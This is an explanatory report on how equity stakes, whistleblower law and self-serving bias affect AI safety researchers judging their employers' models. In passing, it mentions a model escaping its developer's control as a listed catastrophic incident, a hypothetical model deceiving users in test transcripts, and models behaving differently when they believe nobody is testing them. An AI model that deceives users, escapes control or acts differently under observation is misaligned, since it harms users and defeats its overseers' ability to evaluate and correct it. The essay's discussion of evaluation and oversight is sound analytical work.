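SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, has been in force since January 2026 and comes closer to her situation. It protects certain employees who report that a developer has broken the law's requirements. It also protects them when they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no breach of the law.

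The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who runs dangerous-capability tests should qualify, but a colleague who studies how models represent grammar might not.

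If the researcher meets these conditions, she may take her test results to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that they can use the attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". SB 53 does not extend this protection to an article for the general public.

The law had expert support. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that whistleblower protections could reveal more than developers choose to disclose. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator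 Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes.

Even a researcher the law covers may struggle to prove why she lost her job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. SB 53 helps by making the employer prove its innocent explanation once an employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment. But child-safety concerns like hers would rarely meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

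#### Federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so researchers could not yet rely on it.

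The bill would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, so the San Francisco researcher could use it to report a release even if the release was lawful, and would not have to show that 50 people might die. But as Grassley introduced it, the bill protects only reports made to the government, to Congress or inside the company, so it would not protect her article either.

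Congress could also weaken California's protections. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the "Great American AI Act", would create federal whistleblower protections but block state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. If the final text treated SB 53 as such regulation, researchers would be better off only if the new federal protections were stronger than the ones they lost.

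#### European law

Of the laws considered here, only the European Union's whistleblower directive expressly protects some disclosures to the public. Member states apply it through their own legislation. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It also applies to former employees, contractors and job applicants, and people cannot sign away their rights under it.

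A European colleague of the San Francisco researcher would first have to connect her concern to a breach of the law. The AI Act makes this easier by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a release that looks reckless may also be unlawful. She needs reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach, but she keeps her protection if she turns out to be wrong. If she accepts that the company has met every requirement and just thinks the requirements are too weak, the directive probably does not help her.

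She would then have to justify going public. The directive allows this if she has already reported the problem to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She may publish sooner if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists similar exceptions and warns that public disclosure outside them "may not be protected".

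Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has its own rules, which Nanda's agreement with Anthropic mentioned. They cover danger to anyone's health or safety even when nobody has broken the law, so a British researcher could report a dangerous but lawful release. However, the conditions for telling the press are much stricter than those for telling an employer or a regulator.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

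In June 2024, before SB 53 existed, thirteen people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it concentrates on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

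- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
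- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the problem have failed.

The first and third principles would have covered the San Francisco researcher's opinion that the company should not have released the model. Only the fourth would have covered her unpublished results, and only if she had tried other routes first.

Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who was still at DeepMind. The other six, including all four current OpenAI employees, signed anonymously.

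When Nanda signed, he was still bound by his secret agreement with Anthropic, since he asked to be released only after Habryka's post. He was publicly asking AI companies to give up a kind of agreement that he was under himself and could not disclose. Readers at the time could not have guessed this from the list of signatories, which described him as a former Anthropic employee.

The letter's critics found little substance in it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer also complained that such letters contain surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice.

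Platformer acknowledged that the signatories had an obvious answer to the first criticism, which was that their agreements forbade them to reveal more. That may well be true, but people with nothing more to reveal could say the same, and an outsider cannot tell the difference. The answer is weaker against the second criticism, because nobody needs confidential documents to describe the tests a company should run before a release, and Kokotajlo at least had no non-disparagement clause to stop him. The letter is therefore decent evidence that some staff felt unable to speak, but poor evidence of how dangerous OpenAI's models were.

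Developers have since moved some way towards what the signatories wanted. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses comes close to the first principle. Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, and a report about the officer in charge of that policy must go to at least one board member. At OpenAI, anonymous safety concerns go first to the compliance team, which decides whether to pass them to a board committee.

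The fourth principle has made the least progress. OpenAI's general policy treats a leak to the media as misconduct and makes no exception for someone who has already reported the problem to the company and the regulators. The European appendix includes one because EU law requires it. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin who has reported a breach and seen nothing happen may therefore be legally protected in going to a newspaper, while a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence could lose her job for it.

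## Working out what a researcher stands to lose

A researcher who loses her job at an AI developer can lose far more than her salary, because some of her equity may also be at risk. Which part is at risk depends on whether she criticises the company in public, resigns or reports a bad test result. An outsider who knows only that she has "$10 million in shares" can therefore infer little about how much she would lose by doing any of these.

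### What speaking, leaving or reporting puts at risk

A researcher loses her unvested equity when she leaves, whether she resigns or the company dismisses her. This is the easiest loss to predict, because her vesting schedule shows how much she would lose.

A researcher normally keeps her vested equity, but her contract may let the company cancel it or stop her from selling it, as OpenAI threatened to do until May 2024. Under many option plans, an employee dismissed for misconduct loses any vested options she has not exercised. An employer that treats leaks to the press as misconduct could use such a clause against a researcher who published test results. She can reduce this risk by exercising her options early, since a company will find it harder to take back shares than to cancel options. But she then has to pay the exercise price, and often tax, before she can sell any shares.

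A fall in the share price reduces the value of all of a researcher's equity, vested or unvested. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting to punish her, and her colleagues lose money too.

| What she does | Unvested equity | Vested equity | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the company in public | She loses it only if the company dismisses her | At risk only if her contract allows it | Seldom moves |
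| Resigns | She loses it | She normally keeps it, but options may soon expire | Seldom moves |
| Reports an adverse safety finding | Safe unless the company retaliates | Safe unless the company retaliates and her contract allows it | May fall if the finding halts a release |

One person's opinion seldom moves the share price because investors have usually heard it before. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon warned that developers were "gambling with our lives" when he left Anthropic in September 2026, and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent. Two months after he left, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and investors asked for seven times as many as were on offer. They might have paid even more without the warnings, but Anthropic had already told them in its prospectus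 that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The website The State of AI argues that this candour even helped Anthropic commercially, by marking it out as the safety-conscious developer.

Investors would react differently to a remark that revealed a new fact. If a head of safety announced that her company had hidden a test result, they would start thinking about lawsuits and regulators.

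A finding that halts a release directly affects the company's income, because an unreleased model earns nothing while the company's fixed costs continue. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warns that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. Those costs include about $450 billion of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of it under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

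The share price also depends heavily on expected growth. The day after the listing, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). If a halted release led investors to pay only 28 times sales, the price would fall by 30 per cent. Ordinary bad news has had a much smaller effect. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew by only 45 per cent in three months, thezvi estimated that prediction markets lowered the company's value by about 4 per cent. A short delay to one model might lower the share price by no more than that.

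Shares can also give a researcher a reason to report a problem. If a dangerous model would cause a scandal next month, shareholders benefit when someone stops it this month. They have less to gain from preventing harm that nobody would trace to the company, or that would happen after they had sold their shares. The risk of extinction hardly changes their financial incentives because, as thezvi points out, shares would do no worse than bonds if it happened.

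### What Anthropic's staff held at the listing

On 30 September 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The company had about 5,300 employees. These figures come from its prospectus, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). Three months earlier, the gains were $98 billion, of which $50 billion had vested, according to International Business Times UK. The vested share had risen from 51 to 61 per cent, so option holders as a group stood to lose a smaller share of their gains by leaving.

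Dividing $119 billion by the headcount of 5,300 gives about $22 million each, but this is a poor guide to what any particular researcher has. Former employees hold some of the options but are not in the headcount. A few people hold very large numbers of options. The chief financial officer alone received 14 million in 2024, worth roughly $1 billion at the proposed price range. More than four fifths of the workforce in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, when Anthropic had about 940 employees.

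Joining early matters mainly because the same grant bought so many more shares. Suppose Anthropic gave three employees equity over $100,000 worth of shares, valued at the time they received it:

- At 52 cents a share, the average exercise price of options outstanding at the end of 2023, the first employee gets about 192,000 options. At $83 they are worth $15.9 million.
- At $1.30, the average for 2024, the second gets about 77,000 options, worth $6.3 million.
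- At $25.91, the price in the tender offer of April 2026, the third gets about 3,900 restricted stock units, worth $320,000.

An outsider can therefore make a better guess from a researcher's joining date alone than from the company's average, though the size of the original grant still matters a great deal.

The options total also leaves out restricted stock and shares that people already own. Financial Express reports that directors, officers, current and former staff, and consultants, excluding the founders, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day. If that was a tenth of their holdings, they had about 3.2 billion shares and rights to shares, worth roughly $260 billion at the listing price before exercise costs. This is a rough inference from a sale limit, but it suggests that option gains were only part of what Anthropic's people held.

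Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 non-founder Anthropic employees had at least $100 million in equity. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Both used models built on public information, and Reuters could not verify either result. For comparison, Fortune (2026) reports that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes worth more than $100 million after that company's listing. If Sacra is right, at least 2,500 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had less than $1 million in vested equity, so some researchers there may not be rich yet.

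A hypothetical researcher holds 100,000 vested options at the average exercise price of $2.91. At $83 a share, they are worth $80.09 each, or about $8.0 million in total before tax. If the share price falls by 30 per cent, to $58.10, she loses about $2.5 million.

Suppose she also has 40,000 unvested options with the same exercise price, worth $3.2 million. A 30 per cent fall would then cost her about $3.5 million in all. Her choices carry very different prices:

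- If she resigns, she is certain to lose the $3.2 million.
- If she criticises the company online and there is a one-in-twenty chance that it dismisses her, her expected loss is $160,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance that her post brings the share price down by 30 per cent adds only about $3,500.
- If she reports a finding that has a one-in-five chance of halting a release and causing such a fall, her expected loss is about $700,000.

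The probabilities are invented, and a researcher's own guesses might be very different. But she would have to think dismissal more than four times as likely as assumed here before the post would cost her more than the finding. A promise not to punish public criticism would remove most of the cost of the post but almost none of the cost of the finding.

The share price also moves for reasons unrelated to her. Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha report in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading* that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. The next day they traded at $87.28 during a wider sell-off in AI stocks. Her vested options would have lost almost $1 million in a day without anyone finding anything wrong with a model. Swings of that size make it very hard for an outsider to see what effect, if any, one researcher's statement had.

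### How long they stay exposed

If Anthropic's sale limits applied to the invented researcher's vested options, she would still have 90,000 after selling 10 per cent on the first day, and a 30 per cent fall from $83 would cost her $2.2 million. After selling another 35 per cent in the second sale, she would have 55,000, and the same fall would cost her $1.4 million. So even a researcher who sells as much as possible at the first opportunity would hold most of her stake for months.

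Reports differ on when the second sale opens. Mint ties it to Anthropic's first quarterly results, early in 2027. Financial Express and International Business Times UK, both describing the filing, tie it to the annual results for 2026. These may be the same announcement, since companies usually publish their fourth-quarter and full-year figures together. The terms vary between holders, so the exact date for a particular researcher has to come from the prospectus and her own lock-up agreement.

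After that, most staff must sell through trading plans, which make it slow to react to news. Most listed companies let ordinary employees sell during a window after each set of results, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. At Anthropic, employees use a five-day window around the quarterly results to set up a plan, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. A researcher without a plan who decides to sell just after a window closes would wait about five months, three for the next window and two more for the sale.

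If she has seen an alarming unpublished test result, she may have to wait longer, because US insider-trading rules protect a trading plan only if the person making it does not know important non-public information at the time. A plan she made before seeing the result can usually go ahead, so a researcher who starts selling early gradually reduces her stake whatever she later learns. Researchers may also learn more under this arrangement, since one of its purposes, according to Mint, is to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly, with less worry that someone will trade on it.

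Anthropic's seven co-founders must wait longest to sell their shares. They generally cannot sell until the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or a year has passed since the prospectus, whichever comes first, although they may transfer up to 29 per cent about halfway through. Their combined wealth after the first day's trading was $166 billion, an average of almost $24 billion each. Some of them still speak publicly about safety research, and they have far more to lose if the share price falls than an ordinary researcher does.

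### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In late 2025, OpenAI's units sold for about $430 in a tender offer and were then valued at roughly $483, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). A researcher with 10,000 units would have gained about $530,000 on paper, partly because a corporate restructuring had reduced the non-profit's claim on future profits. If one of her findings lowered the company's value, she might not learn by how much until the next funding round or tender offer.

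Long-serving OpenAI staff have probably had more chances to sell equity than their counterparts at Anthropic. Anthropic's employee sales and buybacks before its listing were worth billions of dollars but were smaller than OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). OpenAI let each employee sell up to $30 million in its October 2025 offer, while Anthropic's limit in May 2025 was $2 million. An OpenAI researcher who sold $10 million of equity in October 2025 may still have had millions left, but she would no longer have risked losing her home if the value of the rest fell. One who joined later or chose not to sell was still waiting for a tender offer or a listing, which The Korea Times expected in 2027 at the earliest.

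Comparable figures are lacking on what Google DeepMind researchers own, but Alphabet's other businesses should limit how much one halted release costs them. Suppose a researcher there has $8 million in vested Alphabet shares and a halted release lowers their price by 3 per cent. She loses $240,000, about a tenth of what the hypothetical Anthropic researcher loses in a 30 per cent fall. Keeping her job may matter more to her than the share price.

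A researcher who holds Alphabet shares also has an indirect financial interest in Anthropic, a competitor. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google has billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spending $111 billion on Google's cloud services. A safety finding about one Google model might send customers to Anthropic, which would offset some of Alphabet's loss. A finding that slowed the whole industry would hurt Google's models, its investment in Anthropic and its cloud business at once.

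### Selling shares and promising them to charity

Selling shares is the simplest way to reduce a stake, because cash does not lose value when an AI company stops a release. However, selling does not reduce unvested equity, and a researcher who sells half of a very large holding may still have a very large stake.

Many Anthropic employees have instead pledged shares to charity. Anthropic matches these gifts three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. UA.News cites TechCrunch's estimates of about $23 billion for the employees' pledges and about $53 billion for the company's contribution.

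A pledge reduces what the donor can gain for herself, but it can increase her desire for a high share price. Suppose the researcher with 100,000 vested options pledges half to charity and gets the three-for-one match. Ignoring tax and exercise costs, she keeps an interest in 50,000 shares, and her charities can expect 200,000. A price fall of $24.90 a share then costs her about $1.2 million instead of $2.5 million, but it also costs the charities about $5 million.

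Whether her overall interest in the share price has fallen depends on how much she cares about those charities. With a three-for-one match, the pledge increases that interest if she values a dollar given to them at more than 25 cents of her own money. With a one-for-one match, the threshold is 50 cents. In general, if the company adds m shares for each share she gives, the threshold is 1/(1 + m) of a dollar, whatever fraction she pledges. People who give away half their wealth probably value a dollar given to charity fairly highly, so many whose gifts are matched may want a high share price more than they did before pledging.

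This effect ends once the charity has received and sold the shares. Until then, a donor is waiting like any other shareholder. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many Anthropic employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI's staff had less control over the timing. The company opened a donation programme in November 2025 after a delay of about 18 months, and employees then had only a short time to decide how much to give.

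TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the Anthropic money will go to AI safety research and to effective altruism groups, which try to do the most good with a given sum. A donor could reason that a higher share price funds more safety work, so delaying a model would harm safety as well as lose money. That may sometimes be true, but a shareholder also has a financial incentive to believe it.

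The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price. If all seven kept their word, they would still have $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The pledges are revocable and have no legal force, as International Business Times UK notes, so the founders could still keep the pledged equity.

Pledging equity also brings influence. Anthropic gives employees a special class of shares with votes on certain matters but no claim on profits, and thezvi reports that the number of votes an employee gets is almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged. Together with the founders, employees can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Someone who has pledged all her equity could therefore have little personal money at stake and still have an unusually large say in how the company runs.

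### Interests a pay slip does not show

A person can have a large interest in an AI developer without ever working for one. Holden Karnofsky left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2024 to study AI risk at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the president of Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, and he had disclosed a financial interest in both companies through her. Anyone who looked only at his own pay at the time would have missed the connection. He later joined Anthropic.

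A reader commenting on Karnofsky's announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development and asked whether he was trying to reduce that interest. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity and that the decision was hers. He added that the shares carried voting rights, so giving them up could affect how the company was governed. He also doubted that selling would help much, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He called it "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and left readers to decide how much weight to give it.

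Karnofsky added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would tend to lower the value of the equity. A pause would certainly be bad for shareholders, but the effect of his main work at the time is harder to predict. He was helping to design frameworks under which developers promise to watch for dangerous capabilities and take precautions, and a company can gain customers by looking careful. His disclosure was still much more useful than a bare statement that he had a conflict, because he named the companies involved and explained why the interest would remain.

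Shares in a former employer can also offset a researcher's losses or add to them. If a bad test result sends Anthropic's customers to OpenAI, an Anthropic researcher who still owns OpenAI stock might lose on her Anthropic shares and gain on her OpenAI shares. She could lose on both if the result alarms regulators about AI in general. Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus that a serious safety incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new rules that hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

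Owning other AI-related stocks can expose a researcher to similar losses. On the day Anthropic's shares fell by about 10 per cent, Nvidia, which makes the chips that many developers use, fell by about 6 per cent. A researcher who sells her employer's shares and buys Nvidia's has less to lose if her employer halts a release, but she would still lose money if the whole industry slowed down.

Nearly everyone with a pension has a little of this exposure. Intropic, a firm that analyses stock indexes, estimated that index-tracking funds could buy up to 30 per cent of Anthropic's shares by the end of 2026. But a few hundred dollars in such a fund doesn't warrant the same concern as several million in options. An outsider needs to know roughly how much of a household's wealth depends on AI companies, and whether most of that is in the company whose models the researcher is judging.

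## Whether a financial stake changes honest judgement

A researcher with millions of dollars in shares might knowingly play down a bad test result. She might also look at an unclear result and sincerely conclude that it is probably fine.

Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of self-deception mainly by assigning people a side in a dispute and then paying them to be accurate. People usually still favoured their own side. There is much less evidence that money causes this bias, and nobody appears to have published a study measuring the effect of equity on alignment researchers.

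### One lawsuit read from two sides

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. One person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the car driver. Before negotiating, both had to predict how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the judge's award, $30,560, earned a dollar.

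The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them legal fees, and if time ran out, the judge's award applied. Someone who overestimated her case could therefore lose money by holding out. Yet *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) reports that in this group's lawsuit experiments, the motorcyclists' predictions of the award were on average almost twice as high as the drivers'.

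To find out where the gap came from, the experimenters varied when people learned which side they were on, as Autor (2006) explains in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Half the pairs knew their sides before they read the testimony. The rest learned them only after reading it, making their predictions and judging what would be fair. These pairs made predictions that were closer together, and they settled more often. They had no side to favour as they read, so the extra gap in the other pairs must have come from knowing their sides while reading.

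The design is based on the idea that it is easier, in Autor's words, "to process information in a biased way" than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Alignment researchers nearly always face the greater risk of bias, since they usually own shares, or expect to, before they see a new model's test results.

Listing the weaknesses in their own case reduced people's bias. In the 1998 experiment, 98 business students worked through the same lawsuit in pairs, and some of them had to make such a list first. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 in the pairs that made no lists and $4,676 in the pairs that did, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Of the pairs without lists, 65 per cent settled, compared with 96 per cent of the pairs with them. In the researchers' earlier work, warning people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be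 biased but thought that they themselves were immune.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs who knew their parts before reading settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing explanations fit the data, favoured there being no effect. They still call the replication successful, because the results pointed the same way and people who knew their side gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped it. It seems fair to trust the direction of the original finding more than its size.

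The claim that people adopt convenient beliefs about how selfish others are has held up less well. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, retested it with a larger sample and did not find the effect. If anything, participants' beliefs leaned the other way. Staff at AI developers often argue that a less careful company would build the same technology if theirs stopped. Outsiders may suspect that staff believe this because it suits them, but given Verrina's result, the experimental support for that suspicion is weaker than the support for bias in how people read evidence about their own case.

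Professionals outside the laboratory can be biased too. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other school districts made a good comparison, and found self-serving views of what was fair. Autor cautions that negotiators may have answered strategically, so this study separates sincere bias from bargaining less cleanly than the lawsuit experiments do. A developer's researchers face a similar choice when they pick an older model to compare with a new one.

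### Auditors and company valuers

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the people who rely on them, but is paid by the company. This is closer to an alignment researcher's situation than a lawsuit is. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer.

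Half of the auditors were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others. The difference is modest, but there was no real client and no fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

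An auditor who approves doubtful accounts may know that they are doubtful. To separate belief from willingness to please, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 members of the public, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of an invented company, each with an adviser. The advisers first gave an opinion of the company's value that both buyer and seller could see. They then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. They earned $3 if this second valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value eight professors had given the company.

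A third experiment used another 112 people and paid every adviser the same fixed fee. It also asked the buyers and sellers themselves for private valuations and rewarded them for accuracy. The average private valuations were:

| Who gave the valuation | Buyer's side | Seller's side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers, on three kinds of pay | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Advisers, all on a fixed fee | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |
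| Buyers and sellers themselves | $11.0 million | $18.4 million |

These people would have earned more by being honest in private, so most of them probably believed their figures. They also underestimated how far off their valuations were. In the second experiment, the two groups of advisers thought that their roles had pushed their valuations apart by about $1 million in total, but the actual gap was almost $8 million. In the third, 57 per cent of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

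These experiments provide less evidence about the effect of money. In the second, some advisers received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a smaller fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. The kind of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even advisers on the flat fee made valuations that favoured their client, although they gained nothing by it and could lose the $3 bonus.

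Money may still affect judgement. The 56 advisers were split between three kinds of pay and two sides, so each combination had only about nine people, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The sums were also tiny. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2004) examined how personal stakes affect judgements of fairness and found a trade-off between fairness and self-interest, which fits the common suspicion that a larger stake can distort judgement more.

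Moore and colleagues suggest that money may sometimes bias judgement less than loyalty does because people notice it more easily. Someone who argued a client's case for a fee can tell herself that she only did it for the money, so she does not have to believe what she said. Without that excuse, someone who argued it out of loyalty may come to believe it. Moore and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that participants may just have wanted their private answers to agree with their public ones. A researcher who has publicly called a model safe may feel the same pressure to be consistent when she rereads her test results.

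### What carries over to alignment research

The experimenters chose cases with unclear evidence, and the evidence in much alignment research is also unclear. Suppose a researcher reads 200 transcripts of a model at work. In 10, the model plainly deceives its user, and another 20 could be read either way. If she counts half of the unclear ones as deception, the failure rate is 10 per cent. If she counts a quarter, it is 7.5 per cent. With a limit of 8 per cent, whether the model passes depends on how she reads five transcripts.

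A small bias can change the outcome when a result is close to the limit, but it hardly matters when the result is far from it. Bias can also have more effect on work that depends more on judgement. Checking whether a model completed a hacking exercise is fairly easy, but it takes much more judgement to assess whether the model would behave the same way if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

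Slow feedback makes the problem worse. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience rids lawyers of the bias, because a lawyer would have to lose many cases she expected to win to notice it, and might still blame the judges. An alignment researcher gets even less correction. A model she wrongly judged safe may behave well for months, and if it then causes harm, she can blame how a customer used it.

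The comparison with alignment researchers is imperfect, because the advisers had to argue for a side, while an alignment researcher's job is usually to find out what is wrong with a model. Her colleagues may respect her more for finding a striking failure than for reporting a clean result. If taking on a role biases beliefs as much as these experiments suggest, hers might lead her to overestimate the danger. The effect could vary within one company, since someone who tries to break a model has a different role from someone who trained it to behave or who has to defend its risk rating.

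Researchers also work for months with much better information than a participant given a short packet of papers. This may make them more impartial, as Konow found information did, although he studied fairness rather than factual predictions. Colleagues can rerun a researcher's test and challenge her interpretation of it. But if they all own shares in the same company, they may miss an error that suits them all, whereas opposing lawyers would catch an error that suited the other side.

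No one in these experiments stood to gain or lose millions of dollars over several years. The experiments do not show whether a stake that size would affect judgement more strongly or make a careful person more alert to its influence.

A developer could test for this bias at fairly low cost. It could give its alignment researchers transcripts with the model's name removed, tell half of them that the model was the company's own and half that it was a rival's, and compare their ratings. Higher ratings from the first group would show bias towards the employer, but would not separate the effect of equity from that of loyalty. Comparing researchers who had sold most of their shares with those who had kept theirs might help separate the two, though people who sell may have been more sceptical of the company to begin with.

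### The argument over Joe Carlsmith's equity

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk for years, announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He wrote that companies like Anthropic were building technology that had at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that none of them had an adequate plan for making it safe. He also warned that his new pay might distort his views, and said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall.

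Adam Scholl replied by asking why the employee was accepting equity at all. He argued that someone who might conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose a huge sum by saying so.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He thought equity might bias his beliefs, or he might see clearly what was best for the world and still prefer what was best for a shareholder. He thought refusing equity would do much to solve both problems, though an employee paid only in cash may still avoid making trouble for fear of losing his salary.

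He accepted because he did not want to turn down such a large sum casually. It could pay for good causes, give him security, fund his own projects and help him support a family. These are honest reasons for wanting the money, but they are not evidence that it won't affect his judgement.

Carlsmith was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If safety researchers were expected to give up their equity without compensation, their jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable, and some strong researchers might take those jobs instead. That is a good argument against expecting researchers to take large pay cuts, but not against replacing their equity with the same amount in cash.

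Carlsmith decided to take the equity for now and to give it up later if his role, or his view of the pros and cons, changed. The weakness of this plan is that he will have to carry it out after years at Anthropic, when he has much more to lose. The participants who learned their side before reading the testimony judged everything afterwards with that side in mind, and his stake could affect his judgement in the same way. He would have a better safeguard if he had written down in advance exactly what would make him give up the shares.

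He has an advantage over most employees because he published many of his main views on AI risk before joining, much as some participants in the lawsuit experiment made their predictions before learning which side they were on. Outsiders can compare that record with whatever he writes later. If his estimate of the risk falls, they will still have to work out whether he learned something reassuring or drifted towards his colleagues' view. His earlier work also cannot protect him from bias when he reads evidence about models developed since.

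An Anthropic employee who owned equity then joined the discussion and said the equity barely affected his decisions. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he did not notice his shares influencing him, and he was not sure he had ever thought about them at those times. Another commenter answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

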